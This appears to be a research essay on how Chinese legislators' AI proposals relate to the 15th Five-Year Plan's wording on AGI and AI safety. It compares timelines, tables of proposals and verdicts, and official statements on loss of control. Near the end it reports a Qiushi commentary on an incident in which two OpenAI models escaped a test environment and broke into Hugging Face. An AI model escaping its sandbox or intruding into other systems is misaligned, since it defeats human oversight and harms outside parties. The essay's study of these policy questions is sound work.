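The term AGI returned in March 2026 in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for encouraging innovation in technologies such as multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and for exploring pathways towards AGI development (鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径). The AGI clause is twelve characters long. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), a post on an internet forum, notes that this is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages.

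AI Safety in China calls the 15th Five-Year Plan's mention of AGI the first in a major national policy document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI at all. The two claims are consistent if a Politburo readout doesn't count as a policy document.

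Trivium reported the AGI line on 6 March, the day after the NPC session opened. The NPC did not pass the Plan until 12 March, and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The line was therefore already in the draft that deputies received, so no proposal from the 2026 session can have put it there.

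If the newsletter is right that the term had been absent since 2023, neither the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 nor the Party's recommendations for the Plan that October included it. Drafters probably added it over the winter, when Zhu's proposal was almost three years old and Liu's almost two.

A drafter could have written "explore pathways" without having heard of Zhu's proposal, although the phrase sounds like him. It implies that the route to AGI is still unknown, and he had said in January 2025 that there was no single path. But Beijing's city measures of May 2023 had already supported "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the AI Plus document supported exploring several technical routes. The drafter could have combined the two, since AI Safety in China found that many formulations in the Plan came almost verbatim from the AI Plus document. BIGAI may have contributed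 to the city's measures, in which case Zhu influenced the Plan indirectly. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than direct influence through the CPPCC.

The Plan contains nothing like the programme Zhu wanted. It gives AGI no special rank, budget or lead agency. It promises "extraordinary measures", but these are to help China lead in several advanced technologies, including AI and quantum technology.

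The Plan covers all seven subjects Liu named, as almost any national AI policy would, but it matches his specific requests less closely. Liu wanted most of the money to go to general large models, while the Plan provides for general and industry-specific models to develop together. It also leaves out the separate AGI plan he proposed and the cheap, priority access to data he wanted for the winners of a competition.

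The proposals match national policy most closely on testing. Liu wanted trusted evaluations to replace commercial rankings, and national policy includes a promise, taken from the AI Plus document, of a sound system for evaluating what models can do. Before Liu's proposal, Beijing's 2023 measures had provided for independent, non-profit organisations to develop tests, so he was supporting an idea that officials already liked.

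The line's meaning also depends on what the drafters meant by 通用人工智能. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024), a trade newspaper under the industry ministry, published an article saying that China had entered a stage of AGI "represented by large models" and urging the country to seize the window of opportunity in the coming Five-Year Plan period. So people close to the ministry were connecting AGI with the 15th Plan almost two years before its adoption, and they were using the term for products already on sale. If the drafters used it in the same way, the line has more to do with Liu's models than with Zhu's search for a new kind of machine. The word "explore" makes this reading less likely, because it suggests that the drafters meant something that did not yet exist.

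The timing is better for Liu's 2025 proposal on chips, which asked for money for domestic chips and a preference in state purchasing for models trained on them. Seven weeks later Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. According to the official readout, he also listed government procurement among the tools for supporting AI. Yet Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, in the DigiChina forum, read the passage on chips as a direct response to American policy. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Self-reliance in chips had been a national goal for much longer, and Liu was asking for more of a policy that already benefited his company.

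### How the safety wording developed

The safety language in the Five-Year Plan has a clearer history, because one phrase in it is distinctive enough to follow.

| Date | Document or occasion | Wording on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | National AI ethics guidelines | Mechanisms similar to the later monitoring and emergency response |
| July 2024 | Party's Third Plenum | Oversight systems to ensure AI safety |
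| September 2024 | TC260's AI safety framework | Emergency response among its recommendations |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI safety among the risks to monitor |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | Technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response |
| August 2025 | AI Plus document | Xi's phrase repeated |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
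| March 2026 | Government Work Report | "Improve AI governance" |
| September 2026 | Article by the minister of state security | A comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks |

A new National Emergency Response Plan, dated 25 February 2025, replaced the 2005 version. Concordia AI reports that the new plan lists AI safety among the risks that authorities must monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. On 28 February, at a Politburo study session on public safety, leaders placed AI in the same category as natural disasters and unsafe food. Both events preceded the 2025 Two Sessions, so only proposals from 2024 or earlier could have contributed to them.

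Zhou Hongyi's 2024 proposal, the most obvious possible influence on the emergency plan, shares a general concern with it but no specific measures. Zhou called for security standards, model evaluations and for developers to build in security from the start. These measures apply mostly before a model goes into use, whereas the emergency plan covers detecting and responding to problems.

In April 2025 Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document so far. The Five-Year Plan repeats the phrase with one change, replacing "technology" with "safety" (安全监测、风险预警、应急响应). The close match suggests that the plan's wording came from Xi's remarks.

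It is harder to establish where Xi's staff got the phrase. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, writing in the DigiChina forum, thought the exact formula was new but found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines and the emergency plan. Other specialists were working on the subject over the winter. A researcher at a state cybersecurity testing centre drew attention to the emergency provisions in TC260's framework. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on governing AI risk that included a process for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. Institutions like these write drafts and briefings for officials all year, so they are a more likely source than a founder who submits a proposal every March.

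The Plan is also vague about what the system should watch for. The only dangers it names are data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. The list omits the loss of human control, which Zhou mentioned in 2024. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, did raise it elsewhere in March 2026, when he told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". That had been China's official position since before Zhou's proposal.

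The premier's 2026 Government Work Report had one sentence on the subject: "Steps will be taken to improve AI governance." According to AI Safety in China, no earlier work report had mentioned AI governance. The sentence is too general to trace to a particular proposal. The planning agency was more specific in its report to the same session, promising to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. A year earlier, it had promised only to integrate safety and ethics into AI research and applications.

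Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, asked for such a system in an article reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He warned that AI was making it easier and faster to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software. Zhou had given a very similar warning about "hacker agents" six months earlier. However, Chen runs an intelligence service with its own information on cyberattacks, and he had already written about AI risks in the Party's main journal in April 2025. He also strongly emphasised political rumours spread by hostile forces using generative AI, which were not the main concern of either Zhou or Qi Xiangdong. The article reads like his ministry's own view and can be explained without Zhou's influence.

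Local governments were meanwhile adopting the wording. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a goal of having a system of AI safety governance largely in place by 2030. The same paragraph sets a target of more than 90 per cent for the use of AI devices and agents, which is the national AI Plus target for 2030 as Arcesati describes it in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*. If a deputy from Chongqing calls for better AI safety governance next March, that request will repeat the city's own plan.

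### Miao Wei turns a phrase into a proposal

In March 2026, Miao Wei, a CPPCC Standing Committee member and former industry minister, called for stronger laws and ethical rules on AI in a long People's Daily article. He also proposed a regulatory sandbox for AI products and a mechanism for several departments to manage AI emergencies together and hold regular drills. He wanted international cooperation on cross-border problems such as cybercrime.

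By then AI had been in the national emergency plan for a year, and Xi had called for emergency response systems eleven months earlier. Miao's article was more detailed than either the readout of Xi's remarks or the Five-Year Plan. A drill might start with an AI agent spreading malicious code through a power company's network. The company, the internet regulator and the energy authorities would then practise deciding who shuts down which systems and who tells the public.

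So the influence seems to have run from the leaders to Miao. This makes sense because a member who develops a phrase of Xi's can still affect how officials carry it out, and the state gains a respected former minister who explains its policy to the public. Miao may have used his contacts in the industry ministry to help shape the language earlier, before expanding on it. The dates alone neither rule this out nor support it.

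Miao's additions could later help test whether proposals influence policy. If the government orders AI emergency drills in 2027, Miao will have proposed a fairly specific idea first. But officials might also arrive at drills by applying the usual rules to AI, since Chinese emergency law already requires them for other kinds of disaster. A sandbox would be even weaker evidence of his influence, because Qi had asked for one in 2025 and regulators in several other countries already use them.

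### Research on whether submissions matter

Political scientists have studied the two assemblies using far more cases than the AI proposals provide. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Rory Truex found that NPC deputies represent their constituents' wishes on matters such as schools and health care but avoid political reform, a pattern he calls "representation within bounds". This finding concerns what deputies ask for, and ministries can still refuse their requests.

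In an earlier article, from 2014, Truex compared companies whose heads sat in the NPC with similar companies whose heads did not. A seat added about 1.5 percentage points to annual returns and 3 to 4 points to operating profit margin. He attributed the gain mainly to reputation, because a seat signals official favour to investors and business partners, rather than to formal influence over policy. A founder such as Liu may therefore benefit from a well-publicised proposal even if the ministry ignores it. The same is probably true of CPPCC members, though Truex's figures don't cover them.

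Xiaobo Lü, Mingxing Liu and Feiyue Li are more optimistic that submissions can influence policy. In *Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature* (2020), they used evidence from both assemblies between 1983 and 2007 to argue that ministries and legislators can form coalitions. A ministry that is losing an argument inside the government may find deputies and members who agree with it, and their submissions then strengthen its case.

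If they are right, the four tests are too strict in one respect. The tests are meant to identify where an idea came from, so a proposal that repeats a ministry's own plan will fail on both timing and wording, even though it might help the ministry get funding or overcome an opponent. For instance, Kou Gang's request for a national computing network could have helped officials who wanted to expand the existing one.

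Signs of such a coalition would include a stalled policy that starts to move after several proposals, and a ministry with a known opponent. The labelling rules don't match this pattern, because regulators had almost finished them when the deputies spoke. The AI law is a closer match, but it has hardly advanced after four years of bills. Either no ministry has taken up the deputies' cause, or the coalition is too weak to get the law passed.

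Zhang Yunquan's 2025 request for very large computing clusters may be the proposal most likely to have influenced national policy. The clusters are expensive and compete with other projects for chips and electricity, so the planning agency would have found outside support useful. But the example of American clusters could explain the government's decision just as well. An account from the agency of how it reached the decision could settle whether the request played a part.

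Scientists and founders also have more direct ways to reach officials than the Two Sessions. When Zheng lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, he also made suggestions for its work, and members then discussed the subject, according to the readout. On 2 March 2024, just before that year's session, the head of the planning agency visited Baidu, two AI start-ups and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Premier Li visited Baidu and the academy on 13 March, two days after the NPC closed. Also that month, Beijing's city government set up a committee of AI advisers, with members from Baidu and the start-up Zhipu, which discussed AGI at its first meeting. A meeting with the premier is probably more useful to a company than a CPPCC proposal, but it leaves even less of a public record.

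### The proposals and their nearest policies

In the table, "possible" means that the timing fits and the content is reasonably close, but another explanation is at least as good. No proposal rates higher than "possible" when judged on timing, wording and rival explanations.

| Proposal | Nearest national policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AGI programme like the atomic bomb project (Zhu, 2023) | Politburo line on AGI, April 2023; AGI line in the Five-Year Plan | Possible influence on attention to AGI; programme not adopted |
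| Computing and data platforms (Liu, 2023) | National computing network; National Data Administration | Policy was under way first |
| Shared computing network (Kou, 2023) | National computing network, 2021 | Policy came first; proposal may have helped |
| National open-source model projects (Zhou, 2023) | Support for open-source AI in the 2026 work report | DeepSeek's success explains it better |
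| National AGI plan (Liu, 2024) | AI Plus initiative; Five-Year Plan | Not adopted; only general topics overlap |
| National team and "sovereign-level" model (Zhang, 2024) | None close | Not adopted |
| Standards and evaluations for large models (Zhou, 2024) | TC260's requirements, February 2024 | Policy came first |
| Subsidies for "AI + security" (Qi, 2024) | General support for AI in public safety in the Five-Year Plan | Too general to trace |
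| Domestic chips and purchasing preference (Liu, 2025) | Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | American export controls and older policy explain it better |
| Very large computing clusters (Zhang, 2025) | Clusters in the 2026 work report | Possible |
| Support for AI specialists (Zhu, 2025) | Rapid expansion of AI degree courses in the Five-Year Plan | Too common a request to trace |
| Tolerance of hallucinations (Zhou, 2025) | None; TC260 treats them as a risk | Not adopted |
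| Firewall for large models (Qi, 2025) | TC260's framework, September 2024 | Policy came first |
| Labels and a law against deepfakes (Li Dongsheng, Lei and others, 2025) | Labelling measures, March 2025 | Labels came first; law not adopted |
| National AI law (bills, 2023 to 2026) | State Council's plan to draft one, June 2023 | Possible for the first bill; no law yet |
| AI agents for cyber defence (Zhou, 2026) | State security minister's article, September 2026 | The ministry's own work explains it better |
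| Sandbox and emergency drills (Miao, 2026) | Emergency plan and Xi's remarks, 2025 | On emergencies, policy influenced the proposal |

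## What the proposals show about belief in AGI and its dangers

Even a proposal that ministries ignored shows what its author was willing to say publicly about AI. Proposers usually say very little about AGI in their proposals. Among the main proposers, only Zhu Songchun defines the term carefully. None predicts when AGI will arrive, and only Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong raise the loss of control over AI in their reported proposals. In the table, "silent" means the subject is missing from those proposals, though the person may have discussed it elsewhere.

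| Proposer | Meaning of AGI | When it will come | Race with the United States | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | A machine with its own tasks and values | No date | Yes in 2023; rejected the idea in 2026 | Silent; discussed elsewhere |
| Liu Qingfeng | Large models that match and pass OpenAI's | No date; forecasts only for GPT-4's level | Yes | Silent |
| Zhang Yunquan | Silent; wants a "sovereign-level" model | Silent | Yes | Silent |
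| Kou Gang | Silent; discusses foundation models | Silent | Mainly worried about foreign monopolies | Silent |
| Zhou Hongyi | "Strong AI", undefined | Silent | Yes | One of three layers of risk in 2024 |
| Qi Xiangdong | "Superhuman" AI, undefined | Silent | Compares security budgets | In 2026, with one example |
| Lei Jun | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### Four questions and few answers

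Liu used "AGI" much as Chinese developers do. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what its contributors heard around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs think of AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Zhu is asking for something else, because a machine could meet that definition without having any values of its own.

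Zhu's view of how to reach AGI is more widely shared. Qian finds in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to need contact with the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, describes three stages in which language models first interact with people, agents then act in a virtual world, and robots finally learn from the real one.

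No proposal says when AGI will arrive. The closest is Zhu's remark that AGI would be the high ground of competition for the "next ten to twenty years", which is about how long the contest will matter. Without a date, the proposals are harder to act on. If AGI is three years away, a government should be buying chips and preparing for emergencies, whereas a twenty-year wait favours basic research and doctoral students. American executives do give dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, is aiming for an AI that can build its own successor by 2028. But Altman has investors to persuade, while a deputy gains little from a forecast and may have to explain it to a ministry later. The lack of dates therefore doesn't show that the proposers think AGI is far off.

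They talk much more freely about rivalry with the United States. Liu called AGI a "must-win" in that rivalry in 2024, and Zhang warned that a China without its own models might be "sanctioned and suppressed", according to Yu. Zhou thought China needed more time to catch up with OpenAI's foundation models but could compete immediately on specialised applications. These views don't require much belief in AGI, since a person can want China to win in chips and software without expecting a machine that matches people at everything.

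Lian Yuming, a CPPCC member and legal expert who wanted courts to protect data rights, said in 2023 that people need not worry about AI replacing them, because they would invent things to balance ChatGPT (translated by ChinaTalk). This comes close to denying that control is a problem, but he was talking about AI replacing people rather than disobeying them. Most proposers say nothing about disobedience, and little can be inferred from their silence. Zhu, for example, has discussed cages for AGI agents at a conference, but his reported proposals do not mention them.

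### From a moonshot to hacker agents

In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, the main proposers wanted China to catch up, and Zhu wanted a programme on the scale of the atomic bomb project. Yu found that a year later most deputies and members saw AGI as distant and detached from China's economic reality. Qian Feng, an engineering professor in the CPPCC, called AI "merely a tool and means" and said the important thing was to understand what manufacturers need. Zhou Yuan, founder of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, asked for better Chinese training data, and Lei wanted AI lessons throughout compulsory schooling.

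In 2025, DeepSeek made proposers more confident about Chinese models, and their requests about misuse mainly concerned deepfakes. By 2026, proposers were focusing on agents, which could run a small business but could also hack into a power company.

These themes follow government policy fairly closely, but the proposers can't always have simply copied it. Many of the 2024 proposals already existed when the premier announced the AI Plus initiative on 5 March that year. The proposers could have taken their cue from Xi Jinping's slogan "new quality productive forces", which dated from September 2023. They also had a commercial reason to talk about applications, since Chinese companies had spent 2023 building large models and needed customers for them.

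Liu's use of the term AGI seems consistent with following official vocabulary some months late. He asked for an AGI plan in 2024, although that year's Government Work Report left AGI out, and had dropped the request by 2026, although that year's Five-Year Plan brought the term back. He had to write his proposals before he could read either document. In early 2024, the latest high-level guidance was the Politburo's 2023 line in favour of AGI development. In early 2026, it was the AI Plus document, which does not mention AGI, as Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. The change also fits his company's move into medical AI.

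The venture capitalist Zhu Xiaohu, who had called believers in AGI "delusional", said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. No proposer has acknowledged a similar shift in the reported accounts, which makes any real change of mind harder to recognise. Qi reversed himself on a narrower point. In 2023 he argued that people working with machines would defend networks better than a strategy of "defeating AI with AI", because security is a contest between people. By 2026 he was recommending that defenders use AI against AI attacks. The technology had improved enough in three years to justify the change, but his company also had more AI products to sell.

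### Belief, money or loyalty

Zhu is the best example of sincere belief in AGI. He asked for a national programme before any Politburo readout had promoted AGI, and he kept criticising language models after the market and much of the state had backed them. Kou also had no obvious product to sell, but his proposal shows a belief in shared computing.

Commercial interest better explains the proposals from Liu, Zhou and Qi. Their requests often match what their companies sell, and the subject changes when the product does. The term AGI also has commercial uses. Qian's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype and calls itself "all about bubbles".

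Loyalty to existing policy best explains the requests made after a decision, such as Miao Wei's emergency drills and the calls for labeling rules that regulators had nearly finished. But people can also use loyal wording to pursue other goals. Qian reports that state-backed labs interpret the AI Plus initiative creatively to justify research aimed at AGI, so a scientist who praises the initiative may be using it to get money for something the government didn't have in mind.

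Chinese developers are short of chips, which gives them a reason to prefer theories in which computing power is not decisive and robots and factories matter more, but they may also sincerely believe these theories. Qian thinks that the chip shortage, policy and developers' beliefs have probably developed together. The same applies to American companies, which have plenty of chips and tend to believe that computing power leads to AGI.

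### What a seat is worth to a company

People who think founders make proposals for money usually assume that the founders want what they propose. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a “Rubber Stamp” Parliament*, suggests that the seat in the National People's Congress (NPC) may itself be worth more to them. He found that over 500 NPC deputies in the 2008 to 2012 term were chief executives of companies.

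Companies led by a deputy differ from other companies, so Truex adjusted his comparison in two steps. He first used entropy balancing, which weights each company in the comparison group so that the group as a whole matches the deputies' companies on financial characteristics from before the term began. He then used a fixed-effects analysis, which follows each company over time to remove lasting differences between companies. After both steps, the deputies' companies still had yearly gains of 1.5 percentage points in returns and 3 to 4 points in profit margin, which he attributed mainly to reputation.

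A gain of 3 points in margin would be 180 million yuan on revenue of 6 billion yuan, a little less than Qi-Anxin had in 2022. That is more than three times the profit the company made that year. Qi sits in the CPPCC, which Truex did not study, so this only gives an idea of the scale. The study's method also can't adjust for differences between companies that their accounts don't record. For example, if provincial leaders give seats to companies they already plan to favour, some of the gain would have come without the seat. The study's figures also predate ChatGPT and the American sanctions on iFlytek.

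If a founder benefits financially from a good reputation, a proposal unrelated to the company's products can still be profitable, provided it keeps the founder in the news and in favour. A public-spirited request would then be weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. It would also be hard to tell financial motives from loyalty, because a founder who wants to keep their seat has a financial reason to agree with the government.

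Better evidence would come from requests that go against the proposer's own interests. If Zhou asked for an outside body that could block releases of 360's own models, the request would be hard to explain as marketing. Drafts from before the official vetting would show what proposers wanted to say but removed, but nobody publishes them. It would also help to know whether proposers tell engineers and investors the same things they tell reporters in March.

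Spending is easier to observe than belief. Early in 2025 Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI the company's ultimate goal, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. The sum exceeded the company's total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. Demand from ordinary cloud customers could justify much of it, but as a statement of belief in AGI it still costs far more than a CPPCC proposal.

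### People missing from the record

None of the proposals described in the earlier sections comes from Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot or Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who are some of China's firmest believers in AGI. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan compared the road to it with the Long March. Their absence doesn't prove that they hold no seat, since a member can submit nothing or attract no coverage. Timing may partly explain it, because the current terms of both bodies began in March 2023, before DeepSeek existed.

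The same gap exists for the dangers of AGI. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs a Beijing institute whose work includes catastrophic and existential risks. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he explains to a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first. He is not among the reported proposers either, but the interview shows that a scientist can get such a warning into official media without going through the Two Sessions.

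As a result, the proposals probably understate both Chinese specialists' enthusiasm for AGI and their fear of it. They overrepresent companies that were already established by 2023, particularly security companies.

### Better evidence of what leaders expect

People whom the system has already selected submit proposals to officials who may never finish reading them. A proposal can show what a founder thinks the leaders want to hear, but it is a poor guide to what the founder expects. The setting also limits what proposals reveal. When NCUSCR, an American body for exchange with China, asked Truex in 2023 how much room the NPC session left for debate, he said he wouldn't call it a forum for debate.

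Official explanations and budgets are more informative. ChinaTalk notes that a few months after the Politburo's 2023 line on AGI, a People's Daily article defined AGI by contrast with specialised AI and said the technology was in its "early stages". The industry ministry then included AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, with plans for data centres of just 1,024 graphics processors. This small scale suggests that the ministry did not expect human-level machines within a few years.

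Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is better evidence still. In the English text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he calls for taking AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and keeping it "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in a DigiChina forum, says the speech is his first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that he means what Western safety researchers mean by it. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that Chinese leaders now have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns. The speech may partly serve that purpose.

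The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, has been more explicit. A week after the speech, its website ran *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The commentary uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the planet in paperclips because it has no other goal. It gives the sceptics' case before concluding that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. It blames America's light regulation, so the commentary also serves a diplomatic purpose.

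In mid-November 2026 the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk from such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view. It doesn't call for a slowdown, but it goes well beyond anything in the reported proposals.

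Chen Yixin, the state security minister, expressed a different fear in September, when he described AI as an immediate danger to the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). An AI that perfectly obeyed hostile people would be enough to create that danger.

The March 2027 session will be a simple test of the loyalty reading. If a dozen members who had never mentioned loss of control ask for measures against it, they are more likely to be following Xi's speech than to have reached the same conclusion independently.

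### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers think today's methods are promising but probably inadequate for AGI. They also wrote that China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from low-cost exports, and that there was no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues in 2026 that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, worldwide adoption and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots, partly because they lack the chips to compete on scale. Four American companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for that year.

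By contrast, Johnson treats the spread of AI and the pursuit of AGI as two halves of one strategy, in which deployment brings in money and political support for advances in general models. Johnson traces the goal back to the 2017 plan, which mentions theories of general AI, and to Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's uncharted zones. Local governments followed with AGI programmes and contests, including one in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies. CSET also argues that China has not played down AGI, even though it is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society.

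Johnson is right that the two aims can support each other. But much of this evidence depends on reading AGI into documents that refer to general models, and Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018. A contest for companies in Inner Mongolia shows that the label was popular with local officials, but it is little evidence of whether anybody in Beijing expected a machine with human abilities.

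The two sides also disagree about why China's computing power is scattered. Believers in a race say that American export controls leave too few chips for very large clusters. Sceptics in ChinaTalk's staged debate answer that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. They say no investor believed in AGI enough to gather them in one place. It is also unclear whether China's AI funding is aimed at AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, at an event attended by Liu's company, iFlytek. That is about $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, new materials and other areas. It could support an AGI programme, but it looks more like industrial policy.

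Events in 2026 weakened the sceptical case somewhat. The Five-Year Plan named AGI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes it harder to argue that the drafters meant only existing products. DeepSeek, whose founder openly wants AGI, is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. A 2026 article in The Wire China cited strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu and said it is a mistake to infer from Beijing's interest in deployment that China isn't serious about AGI. Such models show that the companies are competing at the frontier, but not what the state expects.

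Qian suggests watching what the labs do instead of what they call it. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used "recursive self-improvement", the American term for AI building better AI. By November Zhipu was openly hoping that its next model would be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

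Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which still fits the government better than it fits the labs. ChinaTalk proposed in 2025 that a real race would involve a radical concentration of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The tone has since changed, on AGI and even more on its dangers, but resources remain widely spread. The clearest sign of concentration would be a decision to move chips from many regional centres to one or two developers.
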